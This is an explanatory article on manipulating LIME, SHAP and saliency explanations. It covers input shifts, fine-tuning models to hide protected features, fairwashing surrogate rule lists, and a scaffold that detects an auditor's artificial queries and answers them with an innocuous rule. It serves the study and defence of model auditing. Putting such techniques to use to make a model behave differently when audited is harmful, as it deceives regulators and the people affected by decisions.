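# How post-hoc explanations of machine learning models are manipulated, and how this differs from the effects of ordinary data coding

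## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

A machine learning model learns a rule from past cases and applies it to new ones. A bank may train one on old loans and use it to score new applicants. The rule can combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, so a person can see the application and the score but cannot follow how one led to the other. Engineers call such a model a black box. A post-hoc explainer is a method for explaining why an already trained model made a particular prediction. LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017, are two of the best known. Both give each input feature, such as income or age, a number called a feature attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction.

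*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and used it to find a flaw that a classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into posts about Christianity and posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

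People look for discrimination in the same way. A protected feature is one that it would be unlawful or unfair to base a decision on, such as race, sex or age. If a protected feature gets a large attribution, an investigator has reason to look further, so a lender with a discriminatory model has a motive to make that attribution small.

### Who asks for explanations

Studies of manipulation usually involve two parties. The vendor controls the model and the data. The auditor, who may be a regulator or a customer, can only query the model, by submitting rows of feature values and reading the outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), the vendor must grant this access, and the auditor runs an explainer before deciding whether to approve the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), the lender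 runs SHAP itself, on its own data, and worries about a lawsuit when age ranks as the most important feature. It matters who runs the explainer, because that party also sets it up. Even an auditor who runs SHAP independently needs rows of data for comparison, and the vendor may be the only one who has them.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. It describes LIME as used in financial prototypes and notes some concern about its stability. Hwang and colleagues point to software built on SHAP for finding bias in models and their training data, but they also cite a warning that explainers are only one of many tools for judging fairness.

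The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but it does not prescribe a technique for explaining them. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice came closer to asking for attributions on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that if a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA was decisive when a business accepted or refused a customer, the bureau must tell that customer how it rated each category of data and how much each rating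 counted. SCHUFA nonetheless won the four appeals, and a lower court must rehear the cases.

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. Under the revised consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), consumers can ask for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern these high-risk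 systems to 2 December 2027. Although Article 86 was not postponed, it depends on that classification, so it is unclear whether an applicant who was refused credit can already invoke it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks SHAP among the three explainers that best meet the article's faithfulness requirement, meaning that an explanation should match what the model really does.

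### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a rule may be very complicated overall but close to a straight line near one applicant, and people can read a straight line. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internals. LIME explains the prediction for one row, $x$, as follows.

1. Make many altered copies of $x$. For text, LIME deletes random words. For tables, in the version that Slack and colleagues studied, it adds random noise to each feature value.
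2. Query the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x$.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the recorded outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies for more. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

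Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate linear model from the family $G$, and $z$ is an altered copy. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features at some $K$ that a reader can take in. LIME picks $K$ features and then finds their coefficients by weighted least squares.

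The model receives $z$, but the linear fit uses $z'$, a simplified version that a person can understand. For a text classifier, $z$ may be a long vector of numbers that a person can't interpret, while $z'$ records only which words are present. An explanation can therefore refer only to the features that someone chose for $z'$. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME explains images by switching patches of the picture on and off, and a list of patches can't show that the model relied on the colour of the whole picture.

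A straight line can also fit badly. If the model bends sharply even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can measure how well its line fits the altered copies, and "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests showing this measure to the user with the attributions.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players earned together. In an explanation the features are the players and the prediction is what they earned. If $N$ is the set of all features, the share of feature $i$ is

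$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Reveal the features of an applicant one at a time, in random order, and note how much the prediction moves when feature $i$ appears. The average of that movement over all possible orders is $\phi_i$. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

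Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only way to assign each feature a number that meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its number must not fall. SHAP owes much of its authority to this uniqueness. But the theorem takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine what "only the features in $S$ are known" means.

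That second question has no obvious answer, because most models cannot accept a row with blanks in it. In principle, Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average prediction over all cases that share the known values. Estimating this is hard, so they simplify by assuming that the features are independent of one another. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that only queries the model, can then fill the blanks from background data, a set of reference rows. For each subset $S$ it splices rows together: the values of the features in $S$ come from the explained row, and all the others come from a background row. It queries the model on the spliced rows and averages the outputs:

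$$v(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S,\;r^{(b)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

with $r^{(1)},\dots,r^{(B)}$ as the background rows.

With $M$ features there are $2^M$ subsets, each of which needs one query per background row. Eight features and 100 background rows already make 25,600 queries. KernelSHAP saves effort by sampling subsets and then solving a regression, and here it meets LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's objective yields exact Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and weights each subset by

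$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With eight features, a subset of one feature gets a weight of 0.125 and a subset of four gets 0.00625, a twentieth as much. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show most clearly what a single feature does when it is added or removed. LIME's own weights, which its inventors chose by intuition about what counts as near, do not produce Shapley values.

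Much of the later argument turns on the condition that the numbers must add up. Game theorists call it efficiency. For KernelSHAP it reads

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(r^{(b)}\bigr)$$

SHAP attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data. If someone shrinks the attribution of race, the attribution of another feature, the prediction, or the average must therefore change to make up the difference.

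### Four loan applicants

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. The figures are this reference's own, made up for illustration, while the names and the lending setting echo a table by Hwang and colleagues. A lender scores applicants by the rule

score = 0.02 × age + 0.05 × years of education − 1

and approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Age | Years of education | Score | Decision |
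|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 13 | 0.25 | refused |
| Bob | 40 | 16 | 0.60 | approved |
| Cat | 50 | 12 | 0.60 | approved |
| Dan | 40 | 19 | 0.75 | approved |

Ann wants to know why she fell short. The calculation uses all four applicants as the background data. Two features have four subsets, so an auditor can do the whole calculation by hand.

| What is known about Ann | Rows the auditor submits | Average score |
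|---|---|---|
| nothing | the four applicants as they are | 0.55 |
| age only | age 30 with 13, 16, 12 and 19 years of education | 0.35 |
| education only | 13 years of education with ages 30, 40, 50 and 40 | 0.45 |
| both | Ann herself | 0.25 |

Revealing Ann's age first moves the average from 0.55 to 0.35, and revealing it after her education moves the average from 0.45 to 0.25. The change is −0.20 both times, so that is the SHAP value of age. The same calculation gives −0.10 for education. The two values add up to −0.30, the difference between Ann's 0.25 and the average of 0.55. SHAP charts usually rank features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, so age would come first in Ann's chart.

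For a linear rule like this one, a shortcut is to multiply a feature's coefficient by the feature's value minus its background average. The average age is 40, so Ann's age contributes 0.02 × (30 − 40) = −0.20. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula, but they print the starting value for linear models as the constant in the rule, which works only if the features average zero. Here the constant is −1, and adding the total contribution of −0.30 gives −1.30, which is far from Ann's score. The sum equals her score when it starts from the average prediction.

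Because the lender's rule is linear, LIME's fit recovers it exactly, with coefficients of 0.02 per year of age and 0.05 per year of education. These coefficients make education look more important than age. This doesn't contradict the SHAP values, because a LIME coefficient is a slope and a SHAP value is a slope times a distance. The slopes also depend on units, and are nearly equal when age and education are measured in standard deviations instead of years.

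Neither method shows what would have got Ann the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that companies might inform people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. This is simple to work out for Ann, who would have got the loan with five more years of education or if she were twelve and a half years older. If she were 40, the average age, her negative SHAP value for age would become zero, but her score would still be only 0.45, which is too low for the loan.

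### Off-manifold inputs

To explain Ann's score, the auditor had to submit people who do not exist. One was 30 years old with 19 years of education, a combination nobody in the table has. That one is at least believable. Had Ann been 18, KernelSHAP would have joined her age to Dan's education and produced an applicant who started school before she was born. Researchers call such a row an off-manifold input: an artificial input, built by the explainer, whose combination of values would rarely or never occur in real data. (Real data, on this picture, lie on a thin surface, the manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible combinations.)

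KernelSHAP produces unrealistic rows because it assumes that features are independent. If age and education were independent, any age could occur with any level of education, and splicing would do no harm. The more strongly features depend on one another, the less realistic the spliced rows become. The tabular version of LIME that adds noise to each feature separately has the same problem, because it also ignores the dependence between features.

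Slack and colleagues checked how much the artificial rows differ from real data. They used COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that researchers often use to study racial bias in predictions of reoffending. They altered its rows as LIME does, then plotted the real and altered rows in two dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many features into a few. Even after this compression, the altered rows were spread out very differently from the real ones. The team concluded that it is not hard to tell an explainer's query from a real defendant. A plot of one dataset can't show how common the problem is, but the reasoning behind the conclusion applies wherever features are correlated.

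A model's training data contain few or no cases like the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so training doesn't ensure sensible outputs for these inputs, and nobody will notice those outputs in everyday use. But LIME and SHAP base their attributions largely on them. An auditor can therefore get different explanations for two models that treat every real applicant identically.

### What an attribution depends on

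Ann's age attribution was 0.02 × (30 − 40). The coefficient 0.02 comes from the model, the 30 from the explained row and the 40 from the background data. That all of this is in years at all comes from the representation, meaning the way a feature is coded for the model or the explainer. Somebody chooses each of these four things, and researchers have since exploited every one of them to produce misleading explanations. (Settings of the explainer, such as LIME's $\sigma$ or the number of queries, also move the numbers.)

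The vendor chooses the model, and the attributions should depend on that choice. If the lender halves the weight on age, Ann's attribution for age should also halve. But the vendor also decides which output to expose. Suppose the auditor sees only approvals and refusals, coded as 1 and 0, instead of scores. Three of the four applicants get a 1, so the average is 0.75. It falls to 0.25 when only Ann's age or only her education is known, and to 0 when both are known. Age and education now get −0.375 each, so age no longer ranks above education, even though the lender's rule and Ann's data have not changed.

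Whoever commissions the explanation chooses which row to explain. Under the original scores, Bob's and Dan's attributions for age are exactly zero because both are 40, which is the average age. Cat's is +0.20. An auditor who picked only Bob and Dan would see no sign that the model uses age, even though it uses age for everybody. A zero attribution means only that the person's age made no difference relative to the background.

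The background data determine whom Ann is compared with, and there is rarely one right choice. All applicants would be a natural background, as would the approved applicants if the question is why she failed where others succeeded. With only Bob, Cat and Dan as background, the average age rises to 43.3 and the average score to 0.65. Ann's attributions grow to −0.27 for age and −0.13 for education, and they still add up correctly, to −0.40. With a large dataset, querying the model against every row would take too long, so the analyst must also choose how to reduce the data. Slack and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to reduce theirs to ten typical rows, which served as the background. An auditor who receives a finished chart cannot use the efficiency property to tell whether the background was fair, because the attributions add up correctly for any background.

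The representation of the data is the choice people are least likely to recognize as a choice. Analysts routinely group ages into ranges and merge small categories, often for good reasons such as privacy or too few cases. If the lender's file records only whether a person is under 50, then Ann, Bob and Dan all have the same entry for age. The explainer can't distinguish Ann's age from theirs, though she is ten years younger, so anything it reports about her age also applies to theirs.

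## 2017 to 2020: Shifted inputs and retrained neural networks

Before anyone tried to fake the explanation of a loan decision, researchers noticed that some explanations of image classifiers changed when nothing relevant had changed. Many explainers for neural networks at the time were saliency methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance and display the scores as a heatmap. Many of these methods use the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes, so they need access to the model's internals, unlike LIME and KernelSHAP.

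### A shift that the network cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that compute the same thing and compared their heatmaps. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. If someone adds the same vector $m$ to every input and subtracts $w^Tm$ from the bias, the neuron's result stays as it was:

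$$w^T(x+m)+(b-w^Tm)=w^Tx+b$$

Later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks make the same predictions and have the same gradients. The team trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 to 1. The other took the same images coded from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The plain gradient gave identical heatmaps for both networks. A common variant, gradient times input, gave different ones because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and the values had changed. Recoding age has the same effect for Ann, the 30-year-old applicant whose lender adds 0.02 to the score per year of age. Gradient times input attributes 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 to her age. Suppose the lender starts recording years since an applicant's 18th birthday and raises the constant in its rule from −1 to −0.64. Every applicant keeps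 the same score, but the attribution to Ann's age falls to 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. Her SHAP value for age is −0.20 under both codings, because the average age in the background data also falls by 18.

Whether a method passes this test depends largely on its reference point. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a chosen baseline image to the real one. Kindermans and colleagues got different heatmaps for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but the same heatmap when it was set to the darkest pixel value in the data. The heatmaps differed again when they used a checkerboard-shaped shift, which moved pixels by different amounts. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, passed the test for every shift.

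The team then exploited the flaw on purpose. To make gradient times input produce a chosen heatmap $\hat s$ for an image $x$, they solved for the shift:

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x$$

They drew a cat as the target and limited the size of the shift so that the digit stayed visible. Every attribution method except PatternAttribution then showed a cat as the explanation for recognising a digit. A lender who wants Ann's age to get an attribution of zero can use the same formula. It gives $m$ = 0/0.02 − 30 = −30, which just means counting everyone's age from 30.

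A person looking at the heatmap would spot the cat, but nobody would find Ann's zero odd. Kindermans and colleagues made a similar point about audio and language models, where people can't check an explanation by eye, and warned that an analyst could mislead people this way without meaning to. Normalising the data before computing the explanation would undo a constant shift, though they cautioned that it might not undo other transformations. Grouping ages into ranges, which Hwang and colleagues studied in 2025, discards information, so adjusting a bias cannot cancel it.

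### Fine-tuning against the explanation

Deliberate attacks on explanations at first targeted single inputs. A manipulator would alter one image so slightly that nobody could see it, and the heatmap would change while the prediction stayed the same. That is of little use to a lender with thousands of applicants. Model manipulation changes the model once and affects the explanations of everyone it scores. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of the field, define it as replacing a model $f_\theta$ by another, $f_{\theta'}$, such that for every input $x$

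$$g(f_\theta,x)\neq g(f_{\theta'},x)\quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta'}(x)$$

where $g$ is the explainer.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. They added a penalty on the explanation:

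$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

$\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the explanations are from those the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to accuracy. In the simplest version, the manipulator chooses a target $t$, with ones where the explainer should find importance and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the average squared distance between the heatmaps and $t$. The attacked saliency methods compute heatmaps from the weights by differentiable formulas, so the usual training algorithm can reduce both terms at once.

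Heo and colleagues motivate their work with a story about a developer whose income predictor is due for inspection by a regulator. The developer discovers that the predictor is biased and, instead of fixing it, fine-tunes it until the bias no longer shows. Heo and colleagues tried this on Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census and used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained their classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. LRP gave race and sex high importance. After they fine-tuned the classifier towards a target explanation that gave both features zero importance, the importance of race and sex dropped and the accuracy was essentially the same. The regulator in the story can't tell that the predictor was changed, because there is no original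 explanation to compare with.

The Adult example is only an illustration, and all the measurements were made on images. The team fine-tuned three well-known networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 image classes, to fool LRP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM highlights the broad regions that a network relied on. The team distinguished passive fooling, which makes explanations uninformative, from active fooling, which makes them false. For passive fooling, they moved the importance to the border of the picture, suppressed the pixels that had originally scored highest, or shifted the centre of the heatmap away from its original position. For active fooling, they pasted elephants and fire engines into the same pictures and trained the network to swap their heatmaps. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each manipulation fooled the explainer it targeted.

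| Manipulation | Explainer | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance moved to the border | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Top pixels suppressed | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Centre of heatmap moved | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Heatmaps swapped (elephant) | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
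| | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |

Passive fooling nearly always worked on more than half of the images. Swapping was much less reliable, and on DenseNet121 it hardly ever worked. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the researchers set the success thresholds by comparing the numbers with how the heatmaps looked.

Accuracy fell by around two percentage points when the network's first guess had to be right (top-1) and by around one point when any one of its first five guesses could be right (top-5). In the worst reported case, moving the LRP heatmap to the border lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 73.0%.

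A manipulation aimed at one explainer sometimes fooled others. When the team moved ResNet50's LRP heatmaps to the border, the change also fooled the plain gradient on 81.1% of images and Grad-CAM on 42.1%. But when the team targeted Grad-CAM, the change fooled LRP on only 0.8% of images and the plain gradient on none, so an auditor who ran all three would have seen them produce different heatmaps.

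Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned network had come to rely on different pixels, which would make the new heatmaps correct. Using DenseNet121, they disturbed pixels in order of supposed importance and recorded how much the prediction worsened. The pixels ranked highest in the original heatmap mattered about as much to the fine-tuned network as to the original one, while those ranked highest in the new heatmap mattered less than randomly chosen ones. So at least in this case, fine-tuning had changed the explanation but mostly not the pixels the network relied on.

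SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. The model lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy before SmoothGrad's heatmaps looked convincingly wrong. A manipulator can change the model's gradient at one point with fairly little effect on its predictions, but changing it the same way over a whole neighbourhood interferes with the predictions there.

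Later work applied the same method to other kinds of explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) concerns explanations of what a refused applicant would have to change to be approved. It describes training a model so that a particular small change to the data of people outside the protected group gives them a much easier route to approval. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, used a similar two-part loss against methods for interpreting the inside of an image network. With one penalty they changed the pictures that researchers use to describe what a single neuron responds to. Circuits, which are small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable task, partly withstood that penalty, so they designed another that changed the circuits too. Among defences, Baniecki and Biecek list later work that certifies that no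 manipulated explanation exists within a given range of weights.

### Why real data leave the gradients free

Heo and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model can manipulate its explanations, but gave only a brief intuition for why. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gave a proof, and its loan example illustrates most of the idea.

A bank scores applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the score, before the bank converts it to a probability, consists of these weights, so anyone who looks at it sees that gender dominates. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is 40% of income for everyone. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is therefore zero, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decisions. Anders and colleagues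 added 1,000 times that quantity.

| Feature | Original weight | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0 | −1,000 |

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial features, though the bank discriminates exactly as much as before. On a chart of income against taxes, all real applicants lie on one line. Their scores determine how the model's output changes along that line, but not how steeply it rises or falls to either side. The gradient includes those sideways slopes, and the bank can set them as it likes.

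Anders and colleagues tested explainers that use gradients, but the shortcut for linear rules gives a similar result for SHAP. An applicant whose income is one unit above average gets +400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, while gender never gets more than 1.8 in either direction. KernelSHAP is vulnerable because some of its spliced rows combine incomes and taxes that don't match.

The theorem extends this to curved surfaces and to any smooth classifier with bounded gradients. Suppose the inputs have $D$ dimensions but real data vary in only $d$ of them. Then for any classifier $g$ and any target explanation $h^t$ there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that agrees with $g$ on all real data and whose gradient satisfies

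$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h^t_i(x)\bigr)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

Most of the proof shows that $\tilde g$ exists. The bound itself is simple to derive. The gradient and the target are first rescaled so that no component of either exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. They can then differ by at most 1 in each of the $d$ directions along the data, and the manipulator makes them match exactly in all the other directions. The squared difference, averaged over all $D$ directions, is therefore at most $d/D$.

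The smaller $d/D$ is, the more worrying this is. If images have 1,000 pixels but vary in only ten directions, the bound is 0.01, and the manipulator can produce almost any heatmap. In the loan example $d$ is 2 and $D$ is 3, so the bound is 0.67. The largest possible miss is 1, so this guarantees the manipulator very little. The bank also never reduced the weight on gender, which is still 0.9. It made that weight look small by adding two huge ones that nearly cancel, and an attentive auditor might well ask why they are there. To shrink the gender weight itself, the bank would need a redundancy that involves gender, such as a second feature from which gender can be deduced. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified.

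For image networks they could not write down $\tilde g$ directly, so they trained it with a loss like that of Heo and colleagues. Their loss penalizes differences between the new network's output and the old one's on each training image, whereas Heo and colleagues had only tried to preserve accuracy. They chose a picture of the number 42 as the target heatmap. On three image datasets the manipulated networks' heatmaps closely matched that picture, scoring about 0.8 on a similarity index whose maximum is 1, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Based on the same analysis, they proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data as a remedy.

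*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues more generally that every post-hoc method is limited in what it can guarantee, because one can construct datasets and classifiers for which the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. It adds that auditing with explanations can still be useful in practice.

### Hiding reliance on a protected feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, applied fine-tuning to the problem that matters most to a lender, which is making one protected feature look unimportant in a table of personal data. They continued training a network with the loss

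$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

where $j$ is the protected feature and $n$ the number of training rows. The second term penalises the network wherever a small change in that feature would change the loss. The weight $\alpha$ needs some care: too small a value leaves the explanations alone, and too large a value produces a model that ignores every feature and always gives the same answer. The team settled on 3.

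They tested this on ten combinations of dataset and protected feature, using Adult, COMPAS and two bank datasets, with six explainers, including LIME and a version of SHAP. On Adult, they ranked the features for each person from 0 (most important) to 13 (least). After the change, the average rank of gender went from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME and from 4.5 to 12.0 under SHAP. The number of people for whom SHAP ranked gender among the top five features fell from about 3,800 to almost zero. The penalty does not use LIME or SHAP, so this is stronger evidence of transfer than the mixed results on images.

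The predictions changed more than the abstract's phrase "little change in accuracy" might suggest. Accuracy on unseen data fell by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points on Adult, COMPAS and the bank marketing data, and by 4.2 to 5.8 points on the small German credit dataset. The share of people who received a different prediction was about 7% on the marketing data, 10% to 11% on Adult, 16% to 18% on German credit and 18% to 19% on COMPAS. With nearly one in five COMPAS defendants receiving a different prediction, the two models can hardly be called the same. Baniecki and Biecek later pointed out that attacks on individual explanations may alter a model's behaviour as a whole, which could help auditors detect them if they have the old predictions for comparison.

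Whether the modified models still use the protected feature is also less clear than in the bank example, but Dimanov and colleagues think they do. Gender takes only two values in their data, so a model's output could be flat near each value and jump somewhere between them. The gradient would then be zero at both values even though men and women got different outputs. Their evidence is that the modified models were more accurate than models trained with the protected feature held constant, and that some modified models' average output still varied a good deal with the feature.

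The LIME and SHAP results are harder to explain this way. LIME queries the model on altered values of the feature, and the version of SHAP used averages gradients at points between the explained row and the background rows. Both methods should detect a large step at least some of the time. The modification may have reduced the models' reliance on gender and also hidden some of what remained. The fairness measurements do not rule out either effect. Across six standard metrics, some modified models were less fair than the originals, some were fairer, and others hardly differed.

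Dimanov and colleagues also gave an example without manipulation. A model that doesn't use age rejects the only young applicant who deserved a loan and approves both of the older applicants who deserved one. Its attribution for age is correctly zero, so even an accurate attribution of zero doesn't establish that a model treats groups equally.

### Swapping in a fair-looking surrogate

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, considered how a company could keep an unfair black-box model but appear fair by presenting a simpler, fairer model as its explanation. They coined the word "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. They applied it to explanations in particular, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) later remarked that the term extends naturally to superficial uses of techniques for making models fair.

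Their surrogates are rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules that a person can read from top to bottom. In their main scenario, a group of people sues over decisions that it considers unfair, and the company must produce one explanation that covers them all. The company runs its black box on the members of the group and then searches for rule lists that score well on

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda\cdot\text{length}$$

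Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the black box give different predictions. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The search program, LaundryML, returns 50 candidate rule lists per run, and the company picks the most convenient one.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the chosen rule list | Agreement with the black box |
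|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Aïvodji and colleagues then audited both models with FairML, a program that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. On Adult, being male was the second most important feature in the black box and the least important in the rule list. On the offender data, being white fell from 5th place to 13th. The second result is weaker than it looks, because that rule list mispredicts the black box's decision for one person in four, and each of those people can see that the explanation doesn't fit their own case.

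A misleading rule list is easier to find when a company faces one complainant at a time, because the list has to agree with the black box only about that person and look fair only among similar people. At the highest setting of $\beta$, LaundryML found a suitable list with an unfairness of zero for every one of the 2,634 rejected women whom the team considered in the Adult dataset. Rights to an explanation like those in EU law usually belong to individuals, so misleading explanations of single decisions may be the more realistic danger.

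The trick works only if people accept the company's explanation. An auditor who can query the black box can compare its outputs with the rule list, or ignore the list and run LIME. To deceive that auditor, the company has to edit the model, as in the fine-tuning attacks, or wrap it so that it handles an explainer's queries differently from ordinary inputs, as Slack and colleagues did in 2020.

In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues thought the surrogates might be detectable, because their rule lists agreed with the black box slightly less often on new people than on the group that had sued. An explanation made for one group might therefore fail when others joined it. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that a fairwashed explanation can also justify unfair decisions about people outside the original group, and that one built for one black box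 can work for others. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice and proposed estimating the risk instead, by calculating how widely unfairness varies among all the surrogates that closely match a black box.

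## 2020: Classifiers that answer the explainer's queries differently

A company that fine-tunes a network to hide a protected feature changes some people's predictions along the way. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that it could instead leave the discriminatory model as it is and put a wrapper around it. LIME and KernelSHAP query a model largely on artificial, off-manifold inputs. A vendor who can recognise these can apply an innocuous rule to them and keep the biased rule for real applicants. Slack and colleagues call the result a scaffolding:

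$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased classifier, $\psi$ is a classifier that ignores the protected feature, and $e$ is what the auditor can query. The vendor has only a sample of real data, so the scaffold also needs a detector, another classifier trained on examples to distinguish real rows from those an explainer generates.

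### Ann explained against Bob

Suppose the lender's biased rule approves only applicants aged 40 or over, and its innocuous rule approves only those with at least 14 years of education. Ann is 30 and has 13 years of education, while Bob is 40 and has 16. The auditor wants to know why the lender approved Bob and refused Ann, so Bob is the only background row. With two features, SHAP needs four queries. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

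| What is known about Ann | Row the auditor submits | Biased rule alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Bob himself: age 40, 16 years of education | 1 | 1 (real, so biased rule) |
| age only | age 30, 16 years of education | 0 | 1 (artificial, so innocuous rule) |
| education only | age 40, 13 years of education | 1 | 0 (artificial, so innocuous rule) |
| both | Ann herself: age 30, 13 years of education | 0 | 0 (real, so biased rule) |

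Without the scaffold, revealing Ann's age changes the output from 1 to 0, whether it is revealed before or after her education. Revealing her education doesn't change the output. SHAP therefore assigns −1 to age and 0 to education, which describes the lender's rule correctly.

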